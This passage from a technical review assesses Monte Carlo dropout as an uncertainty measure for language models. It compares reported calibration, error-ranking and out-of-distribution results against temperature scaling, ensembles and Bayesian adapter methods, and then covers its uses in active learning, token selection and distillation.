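MC dropout with 10 passes reduced the average calibration error by 17%, while temperature scaling reduced it by 66% and added less than a millisecond per batch. *UAT-LITE*'s own method also runs 10 passes, and it reduces the attention given to tokens whose embeddings vary most between dropout masks. It took 22.7 times as long as an ordinary pass, and its average calibration error was 9.6 points, slightly worse than that of plain MC dropout with 10 passes. Adding temperature scaling lowered the error to 3.8 points, which was no better than temperature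 scaling alone.

The three dropout versions differ more than one would expect. The version with a rate of 0.1 throughout used five passes and made calibration on MNLI worse, while the 10-pass version made it considerably better. Doubling the number of passes should not normally have such a large effect, so the set-ups probably differed in some other way. Dropout's effect on calibration evidently depends on how it is set up, whereas temperature scaling is fitted to each model. The one disadvantage of temperature scaling is that it needs labelled examples.

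Neither temperature scaling nor dropout improved the ranking of errors much. On MNLI, the area under the risk–coverage curve was 0.145 for ordinary BERT, 0.144 with temperature scaling and 0.148 with 10-pass dropout. On SQuAD 2.0, the figures were 0.319, 0.319 and 0.315. *UAT-LITE* ranked predictions by the highest probability after averaging, which had helped in Shelmanov and colleagues' experiments but made almost no difference here. It doesn't report the same test for mutual information or probability variance, so it leaves open whether disagreement between passes would have ranked the errors better.

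A fixed confidence threshold can make better calibration look like better ranking. Suppose a system answers only when its confidence is at least 90%. On MNLI, these were the results:

| Method | Share answered | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 39% | 88.2% |
| MC dropout, 10 passes | 30% | 89.8% |
| Temperature scaling | 18% | 94.3% |

Temperature scaling only lowers the stated confidences, but because fewer answers then reach 90%, it seems to select much better ones. At a threshold of 80%, it answers 38% of the questions with 88.5% accuracy, almost the same as ordinary BERT at a threshold of 90%. The higher accuracy of MC dropout at the same threshold has a similar explanation. A fair comparison of how well the methods rank answers has to hold the share of answered questions constant, as AUROC and the risk–coverage curve effectively do.

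MC dropout did not make BERT more accurate either. BERT's accuracy on MNLI was 70.9% with MC dropout and 71.6% with an ordinary pass, and the standard deviation between runs was about 0.5 points.

### Generated answers

There are fewer direct comparisons for text-generating models, and their results conflict. *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested MC dropout as one of ten baselines on seven open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering questions from six datasets, grouped into four domains. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the seven models.

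| Method | Mathematics | Reasoning | Knowledge | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout, five passes | 52.3% | 50.1% | 51.0% | 53.7% |
| Highest token probability | 65.0% | 54.6% | 54.5% | 58.3% |
| Entropy of the token distributions | 66.1% | 55.2% | 54.9% | 59.0% |
| Average entropy over five sampled answers | 65.4% | 54.6% | 52.9% | 56.8% |
| Similarity of answers to five altered prompts | 65.4% | 51.6% | 56.1% | 59.0% |
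| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 52.3% | 46.6% | 47.6% | 50.4% |
| Chain-of-Embedding | 75.2% | 63.5% | 63.9% | 65.0% |

MC dropout was barely better than guessing, and in every domain it did worse on average than the token probabilities from a single pass. Wang and colleagues' own method, Chain-of-Embedding, did best, and it needs no labels or extra passes. It averages the hidden states over all the tokens of an answer at each layer, then measures how far this average moves and how much its direction changes from one layer to the next.

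It is unclear how much of this failure is due to dropout itself. Wang and colleagues give the formula and the number of passes for this baseline but not the dropout rate or the layers, and many configurations for recent open models set dropout to zero. Identical passes would have given every answer a variance of zero and made the AUROC exactly 50%. It ranged from 44.7% to 64.2% across models and domains, so the passes did differ. Because the models always chose the most likely token, random sampling doesn't explain the differences, but either active dropout or small rounding errors between runs could.

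The formula also makes the test weak. Each pass generates its own answer, and the method takes the highest probability at every token, averages these over the answer, and computes the variance of the five averages. Over hundreds of tokens of reasoning, a few unstable tokens hardly change the average, and the score does not depend on whether the passes reached the same conclusion. In the translation experiments described earlier, a similar variance also did worse than an ordinary probability, while the mean over masks did better. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues compared the final answers of networks altered by noise and found small but fairly consistent gains. The small number of passes probably matters less, since in the earlier calculation using only five passes reduced an AUROC from 75% to 70%, not to nearly 50%.

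Yang, Ravikumar and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Modeling for Selective Question Answering*, report a far more favourable result. They used a software library that some of them had written at the company Themis AI to convert two models, BERT and Llama 2-Chat 7B, into versions that output uncertainty scores. They trained BERT to pick out answers from passages in SQuAD 2.0 and tested it on 5,928 answerable questions. They converted Llama 2-Chat 7B without further training and tested it on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. The table gives each system's accuracy when it answers only the questions with the lowest uncertainty.

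| Share answered | BERT, softmax | BERT, MC dropout | Llama 2, softmax | Llama 2, epistemic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70.6% | 72.4% | 57.2% | 57.2% |
| 50% | 76.4% | 83.9% | 61.2% | 67.1% |
| 20% | 73.6% | 89.3% | 54.1% | 71.5% |
| 10% | 64.9% | 91.6% | 53.7% | 79.7% |
| 1% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 38.5% | 100.0% |

The Llama 2 score presumably also comes from MC dropout, because the conversion involved no training. Using dropout to decline half the questions cut BERT's error rate from 27.6% to 16.1%. An ensemble of five models did about equally well when it declined half the questions, with an error rate of 16.4%, but took five times as long as the original model.

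The softmax baseline is hard to believe. BERT's most confident 1% of answers were almost all wrong, whereas the softmax baseline performed well in the studies by Shelmanov and Vazhentsev. The choice of questions may partly explain this. A model trained on SQuAD 2.0 learns to recognise unanswerable questions, and on a test with only answerable ones, every confident "no answer" counts as an error. But that would not explain why the dropout score doesn't have the same problem. The gap between the two columns is therefore poor evidence of how much dropout improves on a sound softmax baseline. The dropout column is more informative by itself, since accuracy rises steadily as the system answers fewer questions.

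Yang and colleagues offer thin evidence for their conclusion that regenerating an answer until its uncertainty is very low produces only correct answers, "eliminating hallucinations". The 38.5% in the last row matches 5 right answers out of 13, so the 100% beside it probably comes from about 13 answers too. They also judged correctness automatically, by similarity to reference answers.

As with classifiers, they found that an ensemble can noticeably improve accuracy, while MC dropout makes little difference. Over all the SQuAD 2.0 test questions, including the unanswerable ones, BERT exactly matched the reference answer 72.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for MC dropout and 75.0% for the ensemble.

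### Questions with several right answers

All these tests treat each question as having one right answer. Tomov and colleagues explain why disagreement should be informative for such questions. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction, so when it is high, the average must be spread out. With two possible answers, for example, a mutual information of 0.6 nats implies that neither has an averaged probability above about 71%. The right answer therefore has at most about 71%, so the model's prediction must be some way from the truth.

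Low disagreement is less reassuring, because a model can be confidently wrong. Tomov and colleagues show that a low average loss limits how often this can happen. If a model assigns 99% probability to a wrong answer, its loss on that question is at least 4.6 nats. A model with an average loss of 0.46 nats can therefore make such mistakes on at most 10% of questions.

These arguments fail when a question has several right answers, because a prediction spread across those answers may be correct. To measure the effect, Tomov and colleagues built two datasets, MAQA* with 468 questions and AmbigQA* with 2,553. They estimated the true distribution of answers by counting how often each one is stated in English Wikipedia. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, or probabilities of 35%, 36% and 29%. Counts from two other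 collections of text produced similar distributions.

They then tested how well each method ranks questions by epistemic uncertainty, again measured as the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's. A ranking score of 0.5 is chance level. The ranges cover six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. A probe is a small model trained to predict the uncertainty from the language model's hidden states.

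| Method | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Mutual information among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Mutual information fell to chance performance on MAQA*. The probes did slightly better there but still ranked questions poorly.

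One of Tomov and colleagues' proofs applies to MC dropout, although they did not test the method. As noted earlier, networks can disagree completely while their average matches the truth. This holds for any collection of networks, including those that dropout masks produce. It also holds when disagreement is measured by logit variance, because the logits can vary widely between masks while the averaged probabilities are exactly right.

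The proof shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often. Networks that differ only in their dropout masks share the same trained weights, so they may settle on different right answers less often than three models from different companies, and the near-chance results may not fully apply to dropout. In the Bayesian interpretation, mutual information measures how unsure one should be about which network is right, and that can be high even when the average of the networks happens to be correct.

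The study also doesn't measure errors directly. A model that gives 98% to heat and 1% each to fuel and oxygen will almost never answer the question about the fire triangle wrongly. Yet its KL divergence from the Wikipedia distribution is 1.9 nats, the same as if it had given the right answer to a trivia question a probability of 15%. A score could therefore fail to rank questions by this divergence and still be useful for finding wrong answers. For someone who wants to catch errors, the more practical risk is that different dropout masks produce different right answers, so the system declines a question it would have answered correctly.

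## Whether the scores rise on unfamiliar input

The previous section mostly covered questions similar to the models' training data, but Gal and Ghahramani worried mainly about input far from that data. A difference between the inputs a model receives in use and its training data is called distribution shift. If dropout masks approximate the posterior, the model's predictions should vary more from mask to mask under such a shift.

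### Detection and calibration are separate tests

Out-of-distribution detection tests whether a score separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. This test doesn't require correct answers, so it can be run even on nonsense text. Calibration under shift compares confidence with accuracy as the inputs move away from the training data, so it needs questions with known answers.

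A method can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose a model's confidence is 95% on every familiar question and 94% on every unfamiliar one, while its accuracy falls from 95% to 60%. Its confidence separates the two sets perfectly, with an AUROC of 100%, but its calibration error on the unfamiliar questions is 34 percentage points.

Uncertainty scores may not rise on unfamiliar questions that a model still answers well. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. The model scored 87.9% on OpenBookQA and 86.8% on ARC-Easy, a science set it had not been fine-tuned on. A well-calibrated model should be about equally confident on both sets, so its confidence would hardly show which set was unfamiliar.

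Good calibration on familiar data is even less of a guarantee that the scores will rise on unfamiliar input. *Calibrated and uncertain?* gives the example of an experiment that has run once and produced class 1. The unbiased estimate of the probability of class 1 is 100%, with zero variance, while starting from a flat prior gives two thirds. The choice of estimate hardly matters where data are plentiful, and most test points lie there, so average calibration error barely reflects overconfidence elsewhere. On three synthetic datasets, all six methods in the study, including MC dropout, were reasonably well calibrated, but none of the neural-network methods was consistently more uncertain away from the training data.

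### Early tests on images and text

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared MC dropout with ensembles, temperature scaling and other methods as the inputs became less familiar. For photographs, they used 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths each. Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted images but got worse quickly as distortion was added. Dropout did better than temperature scaling on the distorted images, and ensembles did best.

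The ensembles had ten networks, though five gave most of the benefit. Making a single network larger did not improve its calibration under medium or heavy distortion, so the ensembles' advantage did not come simply from having more weights.

For text, Ovadia and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to identify which of ten online discussion groups a post came from. They then tested it on posts from ten other groups and sentences from an unrelated collection, for which none of its labels was right. Dropout separated familiar from unfamiliar text more clearly than an ordinary pass did, but only an ensemble of ten networks had consistently higher entropy on posts from the other groups. Dropout in the last layer alone did worse than an ordinary pass, giving more confident wrong predictions. Full dropout used only five passes, which may have put it at a small disadvantage against the ensemble.

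Dropout beat the ensemble in one case. On a task of predicting clicks on advertisements, its probabilities had a lower squared error than the ensemble's once the researchers had replaced more than 60% of the input categories with random ones. All these comparisons used the averaged prediction, so they do not show whether disagreement between passes would have been a better signal.

In "Wat zei je?" (2020), Tim Xiao, Aidan Gomez and Yarin Gal tested disagreement as a sign of unfamiliar input. They trained a German-to-English translation model with dropout and gave it Dutch sentences, which share many words with German. Each masked network translated the sentence, and the score measured how little the translations overlapped. This score could identify the Dutch sentences. Malinin and Gales, who used separately trained models, also found disagreement more useful for detecting unfamiliar input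 than for ranking translations. A change of language is a drastic shift, and Xiao's model was trained with dropout, so the result is only weak evidence about subtler shifts or models pretrained without dropout.

### Adapters tested on other question sets

For large language models, most of the evidence comes from adapters (the small trained matrices A and B). The standard experiment fine-tunes an adapter on OpenBookQA and tests it on other multiple-choice questions. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge are fairly similar science sets, while college chemistry and physics questions are a larger shift. MC dropout in the adapter typically uses ten passes at a rate of 0.1. The main alternatives are these:

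- A deep ensemble here consists of several adapters trained from different random starting points. Training and storage costs grow with their number.
- Laplace-LoRA, the method of *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), puts a Gaussian distribution around the weights of a finished adapter. The distribution is narrow in directions where a small change would sharply raise the training loss, and wide where the loss barely changes.
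- BLoB, the variational method mentioned earlier, gives every entry of A its own mean and standard deviation. It then averages predictions over random draws from the resulting distributions.
- Training-Free Bayesianization (TFB), proposed by Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, adds Gaussian noise to a finished adapter. It searches for the largest amount of noise that keeps the change in loss on a reference dataset, such as the training set, within a small tolerance (0.3% in their main setting).
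- DALorRA, from Zhang and colleagues, splits each adapter into components, each made from one column of B and one row of A. It learns how often to switch each component off, so it resembles dropout with rates fitted to the data.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment on Llama-2-7B in *BLoB*. Each cell below gives accuracy in percent, expected calibration error in percentage points, and loss. The loss is the average negative log-likelihood of the right answer, in nats, and lower is better.

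| Method | OpenBookQA (familiar) | ARC-Challenge | College physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.5 / 12.6 / 0.73 | 66.2 / 22.2 / 1.16 | 28.8 / 29.6 / 1.66 |
| MC dropout | 81.7 / 14.5 / 1.06 | 69.0 / 19.5 / 1.08 | 29.2 / 29.5 / 1.67 |
| Ensemble of three | 81.4 / 13.3 / 0.75 | 67.3 / 7.6 / 0.86 | 30.6 / 17.5 / 1.39 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 82.1 / 8.7 / 0.52 | 69.1 / 5.8 / 0.81 | 31.6 / 13.9 / 1.36 |
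| BLoB, 10 draws | 81.5 / 3.8 / 0.50 | 67.7 / 9.6 / 0.83 | 31.6 / 18.3 / 1.46 |

Small differences in the OpenBookQA column mean little, because two rows seem to have been swapped. Elsewhere, the paper reports a calibration error of 13.1 and a loss of 0.77 for dropout on the same test, and its figures for the ensemble are the ones given here for fine-tuning with weight decay.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, with the newer methods added:

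| Method | OpenBookQA (familiar) | ARC-Challenge | College physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.9 / 9.8 / 0.61 | 81.5 / 14.5 / 1.07 | 42.4 / 38.4 / 2.25 |
| MC dropout | 87.2 / 9.8 / 0.62 | 81.4 / 13.6 / 1.03 | 46.5 / 33.1 / 2.02 |
| Ensemble | 87.4 / 8.2 / 0.45 | 79.6 / 11.4 / 0.72 | 44.4 / 26.8 / 1.50 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 87.9 / 8.9 / 0.94 | 81.1 / 7.8 / 1.17 | 46.2 / 13.2 / 1.28 |
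| BLoB | 87.7 / 3.4 / 0.38 | 78.7 / 7.0 / 0.61 | 47.0 / 12.3 / 1.28 |
| TFB | 88.2 / 4.5 / 0.36 | 81.1 / 7.1 / 0.60 | 46.6 / 16.3 / 1.26 |
| DALorRA | 88.2 / 3.1 / 0.36 | 81.6 / 6.2 / 0.54 | 47.2 / 15.5 / 1.25 |

Dropout slightly reduced the average calibration error over the four unfamiliar sets, from 22.5 to 20.6 points on Llama-2 and from 24.0 to 21.7 on Llama-3.1. The alternatives reduced it much more. BLoB lowered it to 10.8 and 9.8 respectively, and Laplace-LoRA to 9.8 and 10.8. The ensemble cut it by about half on Llama-2 but only by a third on Llama-3.1.

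The pattern was similar on familiar questions. Both studies also fine-tuned models on each of six question sets, including OpenBookQA, and tested them on questions from the same set. Dropout lowered the average calibration error from 18.1 to 17.3 points on Llama-2 and from 12.1 to 11.2 on Llama-3.1, while BLoB lowered it to 5.1 on Llama-2 and 4.7 on Llama-3.1.

Both models remained overconfident on the physics questions with dropout. Giving each of the four options a probability of 25% would produce a loss of log 4, or 1.39, but the loss with dropout was 1.67 on Llama-2 and 2.02 on Llama-3.1. The probabilities therefore scored worse than a uniform guess, even though Llama-3.1 answered correctly far more often than chance.

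Laplace-LoRA's results are less consistent for loss than for calibration error. On Llama-3.1, it had a higher loss than ordinary fine-tuning on OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge.

Sampling accounts for less than half of BLoB's improvement on Llama-2. When Wang and colleagues used only the learned means, with no random draws, the calibration error on ARC-Challenge fell from 22.2 to 14.0 points. Ten draws lowered it to 9.6. On physics, the error fell from 29.6 to 22.9 without draws and to 18.3 with them. Much of the benefit therefore came from training with learned noise rather than from measuring how much the sampled models disagree.

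### How much these benchmarks measure

Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* that this standard experiment is a poor test of unfamiliar input. Scores on the science sets depend mostly on what the base model learned in pretraining, so questions unlike the adapter's training data may still be familiar to the model. On ARC-Challenge, for example, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%.

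Their results also show that temperature scaling, a much simpler method, can roughly match BLoB. They fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3-0.6B on OpenBookQA and tested it on five school and college subjects. The average calibration error was 30.6 points with ordinary fine-tuning, 29.4 with MC dropout, 14.2 with temperature scaling fitted only to OpenBookQA questions, and 13.7 with BLoB.

This seems to conflict with the image results, where temperature scaling did poorly under distribution shift. A likely reason for the difference is that fine-tuning made the model overconfident on all multiple-choice questions, so dividing the logits by one number helped on all of them. Distorting an image, by contrast, changes the input in a way that calibration on clean images cannot account for.

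Epistemic uncertainty should also be greatest when training data are scarce, so a Bayesian method should help most there. Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on different amounts of Winogrande, a set of sentences in which the model has to work out who or what a blank refers to. With 160 training examples, dropout barely reduced the calibration error, from 26.4 points for ordinary fine-tuning to 26.1, while BLoB reduced it to 12.6. With 10,234 examples, the error was 5.3 points for both ordinary fine-tuning and dropout, and 3.5 for BLoB.

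The researchers also tested inputs that pretraining was less likely to have covered. In one test, a vision-language model answered yes-or-no questions about medical scans as the researchers added more and more noise to the images. At the highest noise level, the model with ordinary fine-tuning still made low-entropy predictions when it was wrong. The researchers list Laplace-LoRA, BLoB, TFB and a related variational method as much more uncertain, but they don't include dropout in that list. Temperature scaling was again competitive.

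These comparisons all measure the quality of the averaged probabilities. None includes an AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar questions by logit variance or mutual information, so they are only indirect evidence of whether the disagreement itself rises on unfamiliar questions.

### BayesLoRA

*BayesLoRA* (Doyle, 2025) keeps dropout on only in the adapter and uses the variance across passes as a warning that an input lies outside the fine-tuning task. Doyle argues that variance from the whole network would respond to many irrelevant changes, whereas variance from the adapter should reflect only what matters for the task.

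The experiment used DistilBERT, a small text model, fine-tuned on a tenth of a set of film reviews. The adapters had rank 64 and a dropout rate of 0.15. Doyle ran 20 passes on each of five sentences. The last column below estimates the variance of the logit gap by dividing the probability variance by (P(1−P))², using the small-spread approximation from earlier. These estimates are not from the paper.

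| Sentence | Probability of "positive" | Probability variance | Estimated gap variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| This movie was fantastic! | 0.979 | 0.00000 | below 0.012 |
| The plot was hard to follow. | 0.031 | 0.00000 | below 0.006 |
| I've seen better films | 0.839 | 0.00038 | 0.021 |
| The quarterly earnings exceeded expectations. | 0.215 | 0.00124 | 0.044 |
| florgle wumpus theory extrapolates | 0.231 | 0.00032 | 0.010 |

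The probability variance is higher for the financial sentence and the nonsense than for the two familiar reviews, as Doyle predicted. But the familiar reviews have probabilities near 0 or 1, where the softmax compresses any spread. After correcting for this compression, the nonsense may have no more spread than "This movie was fantastic!". With or without this correction, it has less spread than the ambiguous film review. Only the financial sentence clearly stands out, and five hand-picked sentences are too few to estimate a detection rate.

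On held-out examples, the error rate rose with the variance (rank correlation 0.376). This result concerns catching errors on familiar input, and Doyle does not compare the variance with the softmax baseline. Probability variance tends to be higher when a prediction is close to 50%, where errors are also more common, so a single pass might give much of the same signal.

BayesLoRA also cannot detect some differences between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, as Doyle acknowledges. An input vector x first passes through A, and the dropout mask acts on the result. If an unfamiliar input differs from a familiar one only in directions that A maps to zero, the adapter produces the same output for both under every mask. A rank-64 adapter on vectors of 768 numbers maps 704 independent directions to zero. With rank 8 and vectors of 4,096 numbers, it maps 4,088 to zero. Raising the rank reduces the number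 of these directions but adds weights. Like any adapter dropout, BayesLoRA also cannot detect gaps in knowledge left over from pretraining.

In Doyle's mathematical argument, the variance is proportional to the squared size of the adapter's output, which is large for inputs that line up with the adapter's strongest directions. Fine-tuning strengthens those directions because they are useful on familiar inputs. The argument does not show that unfamiliar inputs line up with them more closely, so it does not establish that the variance grows with distance from the task.

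### Why dropout may change so little

A possible explanation, which still needs testing, is that transformers fix the scale of the activations that dropout acts on. Many adapters apply the mask to the input x before it reaches A. By the single-unit formula, the variance of the adapter's output, summed over its entries, is then

p/(1−p) × Σ_j c_j × x_j²

where c_j is the sum of the squared weights that carry input j through the adapter. Layer normalisation rescales each token's vector to a standard size before the next block uses it. Apart from some learned multipliers, the sum of the x_j² is therefore the same for every token, however unfamiliar the text.

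Suppose an adapter has four inputs, every c_j is 1 and the dropout rate is 0.1. The squared entries of (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) both sum to 4, so both vectors give a variance of 0.44. If c_1 were 4 instead, the variances would be 0.78 and 1.78. An unfamiliar input can therefore raise the spread only if its large entries are multiplied by large weights. In the Llama-2 experiments, the adapters were on the query, value and output layers, which all receive normalised vectors.

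The large number of inputs probably also keeps the spread small. If 4,096 inputs contribute equally to an output, a dropout rate of 0.1 gives it a standard deviation of 0.5% of its mean. Switching off whole components of a rank-8 adapter at the same rate would raise this to 12%. This may partly explain why DALorRA's masks affect calibration more than ordinary dropout does. Learning the rates also matters, because Zhang and colleagues found that switching off components at random did worse than DALorRA, even with the best number dropped.

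A small spread has little effect on averaged probabilities. By the bell-curve approximation from earlier, the gap variance must be about 2.0 to lower a confidence of 95% to 90%. The largest estimate in the BayesLoRA table is 0.044, which would lower it only to 94.9%.

Normalisation cannot be the whole explanation, since Xiao's translation model was also a transformer and the outputs of its masked networks differed more on Dutch. That model had dropout throughout the network, and small differences could build up as it generated each translation. Later layers might amplify the spread from an adapter in the same way. One could test the explanation by computing the sum Σ_j c_j × x_j² in every adapter for familiar and unfamiliar questions and comparing it with the measured variance of the logit gap. If the sums stay about the same but the gap variance rises, the later layers are adding a signal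 that the single-unit formula misses. If neither changes much, a larger dropout rate would widen the spread on both sets of questions without separating them better.

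## Uses in training and decision-making

Some uses of MC dropout don't require calibrated probabilities or a reliable warning on unfamiliar input. A developer choosing training examples only has to rank them. An agent that learns by trial and error only needs its choices to vary, ideally more in situations it has learned less about. For each use, the practical question is whether a score that takes less computation would work as well.

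### Choosing what to label

Active learning is meant to reduce the number of examples that people have to label. The developer trains a model on a few labelled examples, scores the unlabelled ones, has people label those with the highest scores, and trains again. In principle, mutual information is a better score than entropy for this purpose, because entropy is also high for ambiguous examples whose labels would teach the model little.

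Jacobs, Maillette de Buy Wenniger and colleagues (2021), in *Active learning for reducing labeling effort in text classification tasks*, tested Monte Carlo dropout with BERT as a way to choose which examples to label. They used 11,850 sentences from film reviews, graded on five levels of sentiment, and 2,212 descriptions of companies in Utrecht, sorted into 15 business sectors. In each round, they ran ten passes over the unlabelled examples at a dropout rate of 0.2 and added a batch equal to 1% of the dataset to the training data. They measured uncertainty by mutual information, the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the variation ratio, which is the share of passes that disagree with the most common label.

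They summarised each learning curve as a "deficiency". To calculate it, they added up the gaps between the accuracy after each round and the best accuracy that random selection ever reached, then divided by the same total for random selection. A value below 1 is better than random selection.

| Score | Film reviews | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Variation ratio | 0.95 | 0.67 |
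| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 1.01 | 0.90 |

On the company descriptions, mutual information reduced the total shortfall by 36%. On the film reviews, the learning curves were close together and no method was clearly better, and each result is an average of only three runs. Using up to 100 passes gave no noteworthy improvement.

Mutual information did better than entropy on both datasets, which suggests that it helps to separate disagreement between passes from total uncertainty. Both measures used ten dropout passes, so the comparison doesn't show whether ten passes select better examples than one ordinary pass.

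Selecting a whole batch at once can also waste labels, because many near-duplicates may have high scores. Jacobs and colleagues tried two ways of removing near-duplicates, and neither clearly helped. Giving lower priority to outliers made results worse on both datasets.

*On the Importance of Effectively Adapting Pretrained Language Models for Active Learning* (2021) compared several uncertainty scores on BERT, including entropy and mutual information, and used entropy in its main experiments. Selecting uncertain examples generally worked better than selecting a diverse set.

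*Fine-tuning BERT for Low-Resource Natural Language Understanding via Active Learning* (2020) uses mutual information from 50 passes but applies dropout masks only in the classification head, so the rest of BERT runs only once per example. This avoids most of the computation but may also lose most of the benefit. In Shelmanov and colleagues' tests of error detection, ordinary dropout masks in the last layer never beat a single pass.

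### Choosing which tokens to train on

Fine-tuning usually gives every token in the training answers equal weight. Liu, Benjamin and Zador wanted to concentrate training on the tokens that a model had not yet learned. To find these tokens, they ran 100 passes at a dropout rate of 0.1 and computed the mutual information at each token. In their example, structural tokens, such as the marker that ends a conversational turn, had the highest scores at first. As training went on, the highest scores shifted to content such as arithmetic.

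Liu, Benjamin and Zador used this score only for analysis, because running so many passes at every training step would be far too slow. For training, they selected the 25% of tokens with the highest loss in an ordinary pass, since loss correlates with mutual information. Computing the loss requires the correct next token, which is available in training text but not when a model answers a user's question.

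Liu, Benjamin and Zador fine-tuned three small models from the Gemma and Llama families. On Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers, selecting tokens by loss was the only method that consistently beat ordinary fine-tuning, as judged by another language model. Selecting them by entropy or at random did not. But the models got worse at tasks unlike the training data. To prevent this, they trained each model to match the probabilities of an ordinarily fine-tuned copy on the 75% of tokens that were not selected. The models then improved on both kinds of task.

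These results support using the score that takes less compute. They don't show whether mutual information would have selected better tokens, because no model was trained on that selection. It might have, since loss is also high on tokens that nobody could predict, such as an arbitrary name, and training heavily on those encourages memorisation. Selecting tokens also saves very little computation, because the network still has to process the whole text.

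### Deciding when to ignore a teacher

In knowledge distillation, a small "student" model learns to match the next-token probabilities of a larger "teacher", so it also learns the teacher's uncertainty and hallucinations. CaRE-KD, the method in *Distilling What Matters*, is designed to prevent this in two ways, only one of which uses dropout.

The part without dropout changes the loss at each token according to confidence, measured by the entropy of one ordinary pass. Where the teacher is at least as confident as the student, the loss is the KL divergence of the student from the teacher (forward KL), which pushes the student to assign probability to every token the teacher does. Where the teacher is less confident, the loss is the divergence in the other direction (reverse KL), which lets the student concentrate its probability on a few likely tokens.

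The part with dropout decides whether to train on a batch at all. It computes the mutual information at each token for both models, averages it over the text, and skips the update if

teacher's score > Q_τ(teacher) and student's score < Q_τ(student)

Q_τ is the τ-quantile of that model's earlier scores. The rule skips a batch when the teacher's masked networks disagree unusually strongly and the student's do not. It compares each model only with its own history, so it doesn't matter if one model's scores are generally larger.

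Each score comes from three passes with the attention dropout rate set to 0.1. Three passes give a very noisy estimate, but it can still be good enough for ranking, and using seven passes improved the results only modestly.

Skipping 50–70% of batches worked best. If both models' scores kept the same distribution throughout training, the rule could skip at most half the batches, because the teacher's score would exceed its threshold with frequency 1−τ and the student's would fall below its own with frequency τ. The score distributions must therefore change during training. The student's masked networks probably produce more similar outputs as training goes on, which puts its new scores below most of its old ones. Late in training, the student's condition may then almost always hold, so the teacher's score largely determines which batches are skipped.

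The table shows how much the skipping rule changed ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with reference answers, averaged over four instruction-following tests. Skewed reverse KL is a variant of reverse KL that compares the student with a mixture of both models.

| Student | Forward KL | Skewed reverse KL | CaRE-KD's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-base | −0.05 | +0.72 | +0.90 |
| GPT2-large | −0.38 | +0.41 | +0.46 |
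| OPT-125M | −0.18 | +0.52 | +1.42 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −3.91 | +1.48 | +2.90 |
| OpenLLaMA-3B | −0.25 | −0.26 | +0.73 |

The skipping rule raised the average scores of all five students with CaRE-KD's own loss but lowered them with forward KL. If the rule only removed bad teaching, it should help with either loss. The full method also beat the best alternative by 1.7 points on GSM8K (73.9% against 72.2%) and by 2.1 points on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. Those gains come from the changed loss and the skipping rule together, so they don't show how much dropout contributed.

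One pass through an instruction-following dataset took 7,860 seconds with the rule, up 42% from 5,520 without it. The increase was about 106% for chat, 148% for mathematics and 170% for code. Skipping batches offsets a little of the added time because skipped batches need no backward pass.

The evidence that the rule finds unreliable teaching is weak. A language model rated the teacher's factual accuracy 25.2 out of 100 where the rule fired and 28.6 where it didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). A second comparison was also not significant (p = 0.26).

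A separate check showed only that forced dropout produces some disagreement. Mutual information was above zero on all 500 texts, averaging 0.049 for GPT2-XL and 0.152 for OPT-2.7B. But any noise added to the logits would also give values above zero, even if it were unrelated to the teacher's uncertainty. The check also covered only these two teachers, and GPT-2 was originally trained with dropout. It left out the newer Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek-Coder teachers, where applying dropout to a network trained without it is more likely to be a problem.

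*Distilling What Matters* proposes replacing the dropout score with the entropy of a single pass, which takes less compute. If every masked network is nearly certain of its own prediction, the average entropy of their predictions is close to zero, so mutual information is close to the entropy of the averaged prediction. One ordinary pass may approximate that averaged prediction. The substitute fails on questions with several right answers, like the one about the English Civil War. It also remains untested, because all the reported results use the dropout score. The ablations don't include skipping the same share of batches at random, which would be another useful comparison.

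### One mask per decision

In *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, Felicioni, Maystre and colleagues (2024) simulated a contextual bandit problem in which a website decides whether to publish each incoming comment and finds out whether it was toxic only if it publishes it. Publishing a harmless comment earned a reward of 1, publishing a toxic one earned −0.5, and holding a comment back always earned 0.5.

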